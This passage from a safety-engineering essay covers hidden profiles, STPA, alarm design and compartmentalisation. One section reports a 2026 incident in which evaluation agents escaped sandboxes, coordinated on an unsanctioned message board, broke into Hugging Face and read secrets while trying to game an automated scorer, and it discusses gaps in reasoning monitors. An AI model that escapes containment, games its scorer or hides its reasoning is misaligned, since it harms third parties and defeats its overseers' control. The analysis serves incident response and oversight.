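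Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) draw on more than 25 years of this research in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* to argue that groups need to discuss and process information more intensively and with less bias. This fits the other results fairly well, because more discussion doesn't help much if people keep favouring the facts that support their first choice.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

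All of this only matters once a company gets the people with the separate facts into the same discussion. OpenAI apparently didn't manage that in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could hack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent has to exploit a known flaw in a program. Each agent was supposed to work in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet and from other agents. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

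The agents found a way to communicate and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have wanted clues about how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it.

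In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The incident is therefore much like an interaction hazard, although the agents also exploited software flaws, which are ordinary component failures. The owner of a model may be pleased that it rarely gives up, and the owner of a benchmark may regard a few impossible tasks as a minor defect. But an agent that won't give up on an impossible task is much more likely to look for a way around the rules.

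Several people noticed parts of the problem before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed something | What they found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team | An agent using the message board, and internet access that the rules didn't allow | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | On-call responders, after an automatic alert | Agents in an ExploitGym run probing the internal network and using a message board | The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
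| 5 July | Incident responders, after a shared server failed | Someone or something had gained administrator control of the server | They took it offline and fixed the flaws they had found; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion into its own systems, which it disclosed publicly | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's responders, after another alert | Unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | They began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day |
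| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Both companies had found the same stolen credentials | They linked the two investigations; OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July |

In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, a team noticed communication between agents and unauthorised internet access, two of the main elements of the attack. OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told or whether anyone investigated.

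People responded to the alert on 27 June and correctly traced the activity to the evaluation, but they let the run continue. Knowing the source may have reassured them, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack things. Agents had already gained administrator control of the server the day before the alert, and OpenAI's account suggests that responders discovered this only on 5 July, after the server had failed.

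By then the June responders had known about the message board for eight days. Yet OpenAI writes that the board's existence, and the significance of the agents' communication, "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" when they dealt with the damaged server. This resembles Vaughan's structural secrecy, though here the information failed to spread within the part of the company that handles incidents.

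Without the missing fact, the problem looked like an insecure server, so it made sense to repair and rebuild the server. Had the leaders known the fact, they might have asked why the models were organising themselves and whether they would do it again. The research model had gone through part of its training while the earlier message board existed. OpenAI later found that some of its models had learned during training to improvise ways to communicate, and that training had reinforced the behaviour. Rebuilding the server couldn't remove what a model had learned. On 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed, agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again.

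### The monitoring that was not running

The models wrote out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, as they worked, and many described what they were doing quite openly. Wijk and colleagues quote one that reacted to the message board with "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". An automated monitor reading that reasoning could have raised the alarm. OpenAI had such monitoring, but had concentrated it on the agents that write code for its staff rather than on research evaluations like this one.

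OpenAI's account includes no alert about the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way. The alert on 19 July came from activity inside OpenAI's own systems that played no part in the attack. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face through credentials its responders found the next day, after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, the company might have taken longer to discover its role.

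OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to training and evaluations of its most capable models, and adopted new rules:

- The monitoring system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour.
- The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.
- If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

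The company is also building tools to stop an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from one of OpenAI's storage services. The first recorded access was at 14:43, so pausing the runs within 30 minutes of the alert, or even an hour, would probably have prevented this access. This is a good argument for the rule, assuming it also covers alerts from ordinary security tools.

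It is less clear that the rule would have changed the decision on 27 June. The responders that day had an explanation for where the activity came from and did not doubt it, so they could have decided that the alert was harmless.

To address that problem more directly, OpenAI is also writing a protocol that lists behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised communication between agents. It will specify which teams take part in a response, who can pause the work and who can approve a restart. Under such a protocol, the responders on 27 June would have had to report the message board even if they thought it harmless. The protocol is meant to cover what employees notice as well as what automated monitors detect, so it should apply to observations like the one in late May.

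### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. OpenAI didn't pay METR for the investigation but provided free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

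The report by Wijk and colleagues is strong evidence about what the agents did, but contains little about why staff didn't stop them. OpenAI chose 26 June to 13 July as the period to investigate, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded the events in May, the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation. Wijk and colleagues also didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI's own account is therefore the only detailed one of the dates and decisions that matter most here.

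OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also wanted companies to keep inviting outside researchers after serious incidents, and they write that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings.

Outsiders still can't tell whether the team that noticed the message board in May ever spoke to the responders who saw it in June. OpenAI also hasn't explained who judged it safe to resume the evaluations on 7 July, or what that person knew. It says it is still reviewing how it responds to incidents in training and evaluations.

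According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents of this kind systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. The proposal concentrates on why the models misbehaved. An investigation limited to that question could explain every message the agents sent without explaining why three groups of employees noticed warning signs but did not prevent the attack. To learn that, investigators would also need alert logs, incident tickets and interviews with the staff involved.

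### How much of this is hindsight?

Knowing the outcome can make OpenAI's warnings look clearer than they were, as with the disasters Turner studied. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war. People who also read how it ended thought that outcome had been more likely than people who didn't read an ending did, even when the ending he gave them was false.

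To judge OpenAI's staff fairly, we would need to know how many other alerts they were handling and how often similar ones had been false alarms. OpenAI doesn't say. Letting the run continue on 27 June looks careless if the alert was one of three that month, but much less so if it was one of 3,000.

The number of false alarms doesn't settle the matter, because pausing an evaluation is fairly cheap. If a pause costs *C*, a serious incident costs *L*, and *p* is the probability that pausing will prevent one, then pausing is worthwhile when

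*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

Suppose staff lose one day's work to a pause and 300 days' work to an incident. Pausing then makes sense if it has more than a 1 in 300 chance of preventing an incident. This policy would be right even though most pauses would turn out to have been unnecessary.

However, frequent false alarms also lead people to stop taking alarms seriously. If a company runs a million agent sessions a month and its monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, staff get about three false alarms a day. If it wrongly flags one in 100, they get more than 300 a day, too many to investigate each one properly within half an hour. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this claim when it already knew what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate.

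Some decisions are easier to defend than others, given what people knew at the time. In late May the team may have seen what looked like one more agent cheating on a task, which happens often in training. The June alert is harder to judge without knowing what else was going on. By 5 July there was much less room for doubt, because responders knew that the server had been taken over at administrator level during a period of heavy agent activity. It is reasonable to question a restart two days later without relying on later events. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

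### California's SB 53

OpenAI's new protocol is a company rule, but California also has a law on warnings inside AI companies. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It requires companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to provide a reasonable process for certain employees to report concerns anonymously. Each month, the company must tell the person who made the report how its investigation is going and what it has done.

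According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), companies must also give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of these reports, except any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report. A protected employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and legal fees. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

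The process is for "covered employees", which the law limits to people whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most incidents the law lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

Most ordinary component owners therefore probably fall outside the definition. The summariser's owner almost certainly does, because condensing conversations isn't managing catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The filter's owner works on safety, but the filter protects users one at a time. An engineer who monitors a frontier model for dangerous hacking abilities has a much stronger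 claim to be covered.

Even a covered employee can use the process only for certain concerns. The employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. Someone who sees a strange message from one agent to another may think it odd without believing either of these things. California's general whistleblower law protects a wider range of employees who report suspected legal violations, but an interaction hazard often involves no violation.

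A quarterly summary could also easily have reached OpenAI's directors too late, because the attack on Hugging Face began 46 days after the observations of 26 May. The monthly updates go to the person who made the report, who already knows about the problem, and not to the teams that might have related information.

SB 53 better suits an employee who has recognised a grave danger and fears punishment for reporting it. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests anyone tried to silence the staff who saw the message board. They would have needed a rule telling them to report a puzzling observation before they understood it. OpenAI's protocol may provide such a rule, but the company is free to change it.

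## Which ways of presenting information help staff find hazards?

A rule that staff must report puzzling observations, like the protocol OpenAI is writing, works only if staff notice something puzzling, and that depends partly on the information they are shown. The product manager of the invented chat assistant sees two good test scores. The problem would be obvious if the manager also saw that 59% of worrying remarks made in passing lead to an alert.

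Engineers have drawn diagrams of the whole system, redesigned operators' screens, written fuller documents and given reviewers more of the code to show people more than test scores. Few studies have measured whether this helps people find hazards they would otherwise miss.

### STPA against older methods

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees. They trained 21 students at the University of Stuttgart and split them at random into three equal groups. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. Together, the groups applied every method to every system.

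Each group had two hours per analysis. Its members worked out what the software had to do to keep people safe, then merged their answers into one list of safety requirements. The researchers sorted these requirements by the type of problem they dealt with, such as a missing input, a wrong output or missing feedback.

| Average per analysis | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
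| Share of all types of requirement | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

STPA took longest, but the extra time doesn't fully explain its lead. The groups found about 23% of the requirements per hour with STPA, 21% with FMEA and 16% with fault trees.

For the first row, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had no list of correct answers, so they divided the number of requirements found with each method by the total for all three. The averages add up to exactly 100%, which could happen only if no two groups reported the same requirement for a system, or if the researchers counted shared requirements more than once. In either case, the row shows which method produced the longest lists, not which hazards each method missed. Each average also comes from just three lists, written by students with little experience of safety analysis.

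*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) examines whether the two methods found different hazards in a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA. Another, with long experience in industry, then used FMEA without seeing the STPA results.

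The STPA analyst found 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst found 21. After matching the two lists, the researchers had 30 different hazards.

| Found by | Hazards | Hazards that involve interactions between components |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 | 3 |
| STPA only | 11 | 2 |
| FMEA only | 8 | 0 |

These counts follow the researchers' hazard-by-hazard matching. In their text, they count nine hazards found only by STPA, apparently because two STPA hazards each matched two FMEA hazards. The last column comes from percentages they report.

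A company that used only STPA would have missed eight of the 30 hazards, and one that used only FMEA would have missed 11. STPA found all five interaction hazards and FMEA found three. Leveson would expect this result, but the difference is only two hazards and each method had one analyst, so a different pair of analysts could easily have reversed it. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the two methods found similar types of hazard and complemented each other. STPA gave more detail about causes, such as a signal that arrives late. FMEA ranked the hazards by multiplying scores for severity, probability and how hard the cause is to detect, which is useful to a team that can't fix everything.

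Comparisons by STPA's developers have favoured it more strongly. In one, described by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and found hazards that a standard aviation process had left out, especially those involving software and people. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, another established method.

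How a method's diagrams are drawn probably matters less than the questions the method prompts people to ask. *A controlled experiment on component fault trees* tested diagrams that divide one large fault tree into smaller ones for individual components, which ought to suit component owners. The 18 participants, from industry and academia, didn't produce significantly more correct solutions with these than with ordinary fault trees, although an experiment this small could have missed a modest benefit.

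### STPA at Google

Google's engineers resemble component owners more closely than students do, because they analyse systems that they or their colleagues run. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (USENIX), the company explains why its site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, adopted STPA. They already wrote postmortems to learn from outages, but a postmortem can't easily help them anticipate something that has never happened.

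The article's main example is an outage in 2021. Google's internal services have quotas of computing resources. A program that Google calls a rightsizer cuts a service's quota if the service keeps using less than its share. The outage developed as follows:

1. Another part of the system calculated how much one critical service was using and got a figure that was far too low.
2. The rightsizer worked as designed and scheduled a large cut in that service's quota.
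3. A safety feature held back the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene.
4. Nobody received a message about the pending cut.
5. The cut took effect and caused a significant outage.

Engineers had paid much more attention to how the rightsizer adjusted quotas than to where its figures came from. STPA covers both, because the analyst has to ask what would happen if a controller received wrong feedback or none. The delay in step 3 gave staff weeks to prevent the outage, but only if they knew about the cut. Google already knew the outcome when it published this analysis, so the example is more useful for explaining the method than for testing it.

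Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* compares the control structures used in STPA with the dataflow diagrams software engineers usually draw. A dataflow diagram shows which components send data to which others. The example in the paper has 33 boxes joined by many arrows, and it doesn't show which components control others or which arrows carry feedback. A control structure for a Google system typically has 10 to 15 boxes. One had only four, yet the engineers who drew it immediately saw that one controller lacked feedback it needed for its decisions.

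Google reports that its analyses have found hundreds of scenarios with a wide range of possible effects, and that each analysis took engineer-weeks of work. Klein, Barroso and Holthaus write in *STPA for Software Workshop* that Barroso alone has spent five years applying STPA and a related method for investigating accidents to dozens of the company's internal systems. Google presumably finds this work useful, since it keeps paying for it. But the USENIX article doesn't report how many people took part, how many of the scenarios would have caused outages, or what the same engineers would have found with another method.

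Google has also had trouble spreading STPA. Training began in 2021 with a class of 40 people. Engineers found examples such as the Mars Polar Lander interesting but couldn't see how they applied to software, so the trainers switched to examples from Google. A two-day course on drawing control structures was too short, partly because its seven participants each brought a different system. A later three-day workshop on the whole method filled within days, but only about half of those registered came. Most who came enjoyed it but never tried STPA on their own systems. Google's results therefore seem to depend heavily on a few experts.

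Google could test how much the diagram itself helps. It could give some engineers the dataflow diagram of a system with known faults, give others the system's control structure, and count the faults each group finds in two hours.

### The alarms at Three Mile Island

Google's engineers often found that feedback was missing, but the operators at Three Mile Island had far more than they could use. The presidential commission on the accident found that more than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, one of the operators, told the commission that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind.

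Other control rooms have had the same problem. In the 11 minutes before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

At Three Mile Island, the readings that mattered most were hard to interpret one at a time. A light on the control panel showed that the relief valve had received the command to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They also saw a high water level in one tank, so they believed the reactor had plenty of water and cut back the emergency supply. But the pressure had fallen so far that water was boiling elsewhere in the system, which helped keep the level in the tank high.

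The operators had readings of both pressure and temperature. To see the danger, they had to combine the two and know the boiling point of water at that pressure. After the accident, US regulators required plants to display the result directly:

margin = boiling point at the current pressure − actual temperature

When the margin falls to zero, the water starts to boil. An operator can see this from one number without picking out the two relevant readings during an emergency.

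AI companies could easily create their own alarm floods. If each component owner sets up separate alerts, one bad update to the chat model could set off alerts about the summariser, the risk filter and the review screen at once, and none of them would mention the chat model. OpenAI's new staff paging system will work much better if it groups alerts that probably have the same cause.

### Ecological interface design

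Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen turned this kind of display into a general method. In *Ecological Interface Design* (1992), they argue that a screen should show operators the relations that must hold between the parts of a system, as well as each part's reading. A broken relation can reveal a fault that nobody predicted, whereas an alarm usually detects only faults that someone thought of beforehand. This makes the method attractive for finding hazards that arise from interactions between parts.

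To find these relations, the designer describes the system at several levels. The top level is its purpose and the bottom level is its physical equipment. The levels in between are the physical laws it obeys and the general functions it performs, such as heating or storing water. The screen shows all the levels together.

Vicente and his colleagues tested the method on DURESS, a simulated plant in which pumps and valves supply two heated tanks. The operator has to deliver water from each tank at a set rate and temperature. One of the relations is that water doesn't disappear:

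change in volume per second = inflow − outflow

Suppose 10 litres a second flow into a tank and 7 flow out. The volume should rise by 3 litres a second. If it rises by only 1, either the tank is leaking or a sensor is wrong, yet each reading could look normal on its own dial. The ecological display draws the inflow above the tank and the outflow below it, and joins them with a line whose slope shows how quickly the volume should be changing. An operator can compare that slope with how the water level is actually changing.

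The researchers compared this ecological display with a more conventional one that showed the equipment and the main results but not the relations between them. In an experiment published in 1995, people diagnosed faults better with the ecological display. Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente then had a few people operate the simulated plant regularly for about six months. On average, people did routine tasks about equally well with either display, but those with the ecological display were better at detecting and diagnosing faults.

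The benefit also depended on how people used the display. Those who thought about what it showed came to understand the plant well, while those who only reacted to patterns on the screen could end up with a shallow understanding and perform poorly. The groups were small. The ecological display also contained more information and arranged it better, so the experiments don't show how much each difference contributed. They are still the best evidence here that a display can help people deal with faults its designers didn't plan for.

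### A display for the summariser and the filter

For the invented assistant, the most useful relation is between what users say and what reviewers hear about. Staff could measure it by running test conversations that contain known worrying statements and following each statement through the system. If worrying statements survive the summary at the same rate as other facts, the display might look like this:

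| Out of every 100 worrying statements | In the conversation | Still in the notes | Raised an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject of the conversation | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| Mentioned in passing | 100 | 60 | 59 |

The sharp drop in the second row shows that the assistant is missing these remarks and where it loses them. The filter's owner can see that making the filter more sensitive would hardly help, and the summariser's owner can see that the missing facts matter to someone. The product manager would see the numbers fall soon after deciding to send the filter only the notes, instead of learning about the problem from a harmed user.

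The test conversations would be cheap to run, and scoring them wouldn't require anyone to read users' private messages. But the tests would need regular updates, because people may express distress in ways the engineers who wrote them didn't expect.

Choosing the rows is a bigger difficulty. The designer of a water tank can use physics to work out which relation must hold, but the designer of a chat assistant has no such law to show that passing remarks should be separated from the main subject. A display that combined the two rows would hide the problem, just as a joint test on a typical mix of facts would. Ecological interface design works best where people already understand how the system behaves, and much of what a learned model does is not well understood.

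Some relations in AI systems are easier to identify, such as each reward signal's share of the total weight. If a chart showed these shares, the owner of the primary reward would notice when another team's new signal had reduced that reward's share.

### System cards and shared maps

People who don't watch a system every day usually learn about it from documents. A model card is a short document that describes one model, including its intended uses, test results and limitations. Rismani and colleagues note that major AI developers now also publish system cards, because the performance of many AI services depends on several models and pieces of software working together.

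A model card for the summariser could report that the summariser keeps 95% of facts. A system card for the assistant could add that the filter reads only the notes and, if someone has measured it, that the assistant as a whole catches 59% of worrying passing remarks. A system card that reports tests of the model alone gives component owners little more than a model card would. Rismani and colleagues treat system cards as a sign that companies are paying more attention to whole systems, but don't test whether reading one helps staff find hazards.

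A shared map can also include what people don't know. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, August 2026) presents such a map of Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The researchers wanted to know what people with different jobs could add to the city's description of Avola in its public register of algorithms.

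They drew a first map from the register and other documents. In two three-hour workshops, six people then worked on it: two city employees, two staff members of the municipal ombudsman (who handles citizens' complaints about the city), and two people from civil society organisations. Each person spent 40 minutes alone with a large printed copy and a sheet of 11 questions, then 40 minutes comparing notes with the others. Writing alone first is a sensible way to handle a hidden profile, because people write down what they know before the group can settle into discussing only what everyone already knows.

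The groups added quite different things:

- City employees added the political bodies that commission and approve the system.
- Staff from civil society organisations added ways to complain. They also asked whether the risk assessments still applied to the current version of the software.
- Ombudsman staff mostly asked questions, such as whether citizens know which data the tool uses.

The researchers merged the six maps and used the result for an STPA. In one of their scenarios, Avola wrongly advises a caseworker to refuse someone benefits, and the person's complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. If nobody collects and compares complaints, nobody notices that many people have the same problem, and the developer never hears that the tool needs correcting. The fault can then remain even if everyone involved handles each complaint properly.

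de Troya and colleagues write that the participants' contributions let them identify hazards they couldn't have seen from the register alone. That is plausible, but the register was only one of their sources. They also interviewed city employees and read an internal risk assessment, which revealed that the city did not track Avola's errors. That fact is central to the complaints scenario, and it didn't come from the maps. There was no comparison group, and Avola's developers didn't take part, so the study can't show whether mapping would help component owners. The ombudsman staff also doubted that maps suited their work. One of them pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

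Even so, a company could try the procedure in an afternoon. If the owners of the summariser and the filter each marked where their text came from and who used it, they would probably discover the dependency between the two components.

### Giving code reviewers more context

A code reviewer may see only the proposed changes, while the danger depends on code in another team's repository. After the caching bug in Claude Code, Anthropic reran its automated Code Review tool on the changes that had introduced the bug, this time with the repositories needed to understand them fully. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic is now adding support for additional repositories to the tool.

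| | Without the added repositories | With the added repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Not reported | Missed the bug |
| Opus 4.7 | Not reported | Found the bug |

Anthropic doesn't report testing the same model with and without the added code, so the result doesn't show how much that code helped. Opus 4.7 might have found the bug from the changed lines alone. If both models had the same repositories, as Anthropic's wording suggests, then Opus 4.7 was better at finding this bug, and the added code alone wasn't enough for Opus 4.6 to find it. Automated reviews had missed the bug before release, but Anthropic doesn't say which model did those reviews or what code it could read.

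The test also involved a single bug that the company already knew about, so a reviewer that objected to every change would have passed too. A better experiment would have both models review 50 old changes that caused bugs and 50 that didn't, each with and without the extra repositories. An AI company could run these 400 reviews cheaply, and they would measure false alarms as well as bugs found.

The result probably wouldn't apply to human reviewers, who can't read several repositories for every change. A short note about which other components rely on the changed code may help them more than a modern version of Brooks's workbook that contains everything.

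### Language models as assistants in hazard analysis

Google's half-empty workshop suggests that many engineers won't find time to learn STPA. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong (2025) argues that developers rarely use methods such as FMEA and STPA because these take a lot of time and depend on experienced specialists. Hong proposes that a language model carry out some steps of a modified STPA, with people checking its work at the critical points.

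In this position paper, Hong expects the savings but doesn't measure them. Carlucci and colleagues did use language models to suggest scenarios, but they didn't measure the benefit either.

Language models list possibilities easily, so the idea is reasonable. Within minutes, a model could suggest five answers to each of the 120 questions that STPA requires for 30 control actions. But an engineer who spent three minutes checking each of the 600 suggestions would need 30 hours. If most were obvious or wrong, the engineer would start to skim, much as operators stop reading alarms.

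A model's output also depends on the description it receives. If the description omits that the filter reads only the notes, the model can suggest this as a possible problem but can't confirm it. A model that can read the code might find the connection without being told. A fair trial would give teams a system with known hazards, let half of them use a model, and compare the hazards they found, the false leads they followed and the time they spent.

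### How the designs compare

When a company already knows that one component depends on another, measuring the two together and showing both owners the result probably gives the most benefit for the effort. This won't reveal dependencies that nobody has noticed. A control structure or a shared map is better for finding those.

| Design | Failure it addresses | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
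| STPA and its control structure | Nobody notices that a decision-maker lacks feedback | Weeks of engineers' time for each analysis, plus expert help | Moderate: one small experiment and one case comparison, both outside AI, and Google's own account |
| FMEA | Nobody has considered how a part can fail or ranked the risks | Somewhat less time than STPA in the student experiment | Moderate: it found eight hazards that STPA missed in Sulaman and colleagues' comparison |
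| Ecological display | Each reading looks normal but a relation between parts has broken | Someone has to identify the relations and keep measuring them | Fairly good for simulated plants, though with few participants; none for AI |
| Fewer, grouped alarms | Important warnings get lost among trivial ones | Someone has to decide which alarms to combine or suppress | Good evidence of the problem from accidents; weaker evidence for any particular remedy in AI |
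| System card | Staff see test results for parts but not for the whole | Tests of the whole system and regular updates | Very weak: no measured effect on finding hazards |
| Shared map | Each person knows a different part of the system | A few hours for each group, plus time to merge the maps | Weak: six mapmakers, no developers and no comparison group |
| More code for reviewers | The fault depends on code outside the proposed change | More computing, or much more reading for people | Weak: one known bug, and no test that isolates the added code |
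| Language-model support for STPA | Teams lack the time or expertise to look for hazards | Human checking of a long list of suggestions | Very weak: a proposal without an experiment |

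## How much should staff be allowed to see?

Shared maps, system cards and extra code for reviewers all show staff more of the system, but security teams often want to show them less. These teams use compartmentalisation, which means limiting what information each member of staff may see. A company that wants engineers to notice hazards between components has to decide how much of this secrecy it can give up.

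### The case for limiting access

The most obvious thing to steal from an AI company is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to develop it. RAND, a US research organisation, published a report on the problem in 2024 and later advised AI companies to let fewer people access the weights, set up programmes against insider threats and have outsiders simulate attacks. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights* and counts 38 distinct ways to attack. A speaker in an undated talk, *Security*, said researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops.

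Methods are harder to protect than weights because they also exist in documents, chat messages and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work to these methods. A thief who learns a better way to train models can use it on every later model, and an employee could give it away in a short conversation. The experts consulted for the paper worried most about human sources, including staff who reveal too much at a conference or a party.

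Telling fewer people reduces this risk. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. If 1,000 people know it, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

If 50 people know it, the chance is about 5%.

AI agents can also misuse access, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Users' privacy is another reason to limit access, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't want an engineer to read.

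Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security, designed to stop attackers ranging from amateurs with $1,000 to states that spend up to $1 billion on one operation. They illustrate the levels with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how the efficiency of another team's secret training recipe depends on the data.

| Level | What happens when Dr Chen asks |
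|---|---|
| No protection | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read |
| 1 | She logs in securely and reads the whole recipe in the other team's files |
| 2 | The other team's leader gives her a summary of how efficiency varies with the data |
| 3 | Someone cleared to see the recipe writes a summary that leaves out its techniques, and the system logs the transfer |
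| 4 | Two people must approve the summary, and her copy carries a marker that would identify it if it leaked |
| 5 | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, so administrators pass on her request and staff deliver the summary by hand |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each company to decide which secrets justify which level. The drawbacks they describe mostly concern productivity, collaboration and company culture, rather than hazards that staff might miss. Of the 20 experts they consulted, one specialised in AI safety and one in AI research.

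### Information tenting at OpenAI

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal security. Several outlets repeated the story, but all relied on that one report, which cited unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft by Chinese AI* (2025).

OpenAI staff needed clearance for each sensitive project, a practice known as "information tenting". While the company was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, staff on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models*. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the system separated even senior staff, frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. One person told the Financial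 Times, "You either had everything or nothing," as quoted in Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. OpenAI has since refined the approach.

The clampdown reportedly sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, allegedly trained on ChatGPT's answers. Tenting would do little to prevent that kind of copying, because a rival can collect answers from the public product. It protects better against an employee who leaks or sells a method.

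OpenAI tightened security again in August 2026, while it was developing its Astra model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of weights and added monitoring. It also paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. These measures mostly limit what models and software can reach, so they don't necessarily stop engineers from learning about each other's components. No laboratory appears to have announced a change in 2026 to the rules on which staff may read about which projects.

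### What secrecy hides from reviewers

Reviewers can't notice a conflict with a component they don't know exists. Parnas wanted to hide a component's internals, but his programmers still knew which other components existed. With tenting, engineers may not know which other components exist. If the invented chat assistant's risk filter were a secret project, the summariser's owner couldn't find out that anyone relied on the notes.

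Hiding a few components hides many of the possible interactions. If three of twelve components are secret, a reviewer can consider only 36 of the 66 pairs, so keeping a quarter of the components secret hides 45% of the pairs.

Dr Chen's example makes the problem look easier than it is. She already knows that the recipe exists and what she wants to ask about it, whereas someone looking for an unknown hazard often knows neither.

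A technique used in OpenAI's Astra model improved its performance but also made it reveal less of its "thinking", according to The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*. If a team developed such a technique in a restricted project that excluded the person responsible for monitoring the model's reasoning, the monitor could get worse without that person knowing why. The article doesn't show that OpenAI kept the technique from its monitoring staff.

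### What people close to the companies say

Little is public about how strictly AI companies separate their teams. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, Buck and Anders report that AI companies have "some compartmentalization". Buck, an outside researcher who often talks to AI company staff, guesses that working as a technical employee closes more than half of the gap between what someone like him knows and what the chief executive knows. If he is right, the barriers are far from complete, but an employee could still be missing a lot.

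Buck also thinks that secrets about algorithms and model architecture have mattered least for safety. He would rather know how companies train models to behave well, and how they combine this with training for other abilities. If he's right, a company could keep many of its most valuable methods secret and still tell safety reviewers most of what they need. But he names one exception, the use of reinforcement learning to train models that reason step by step, which OpenAI at first kept fairly secret. Astra's technique looks like another exception.

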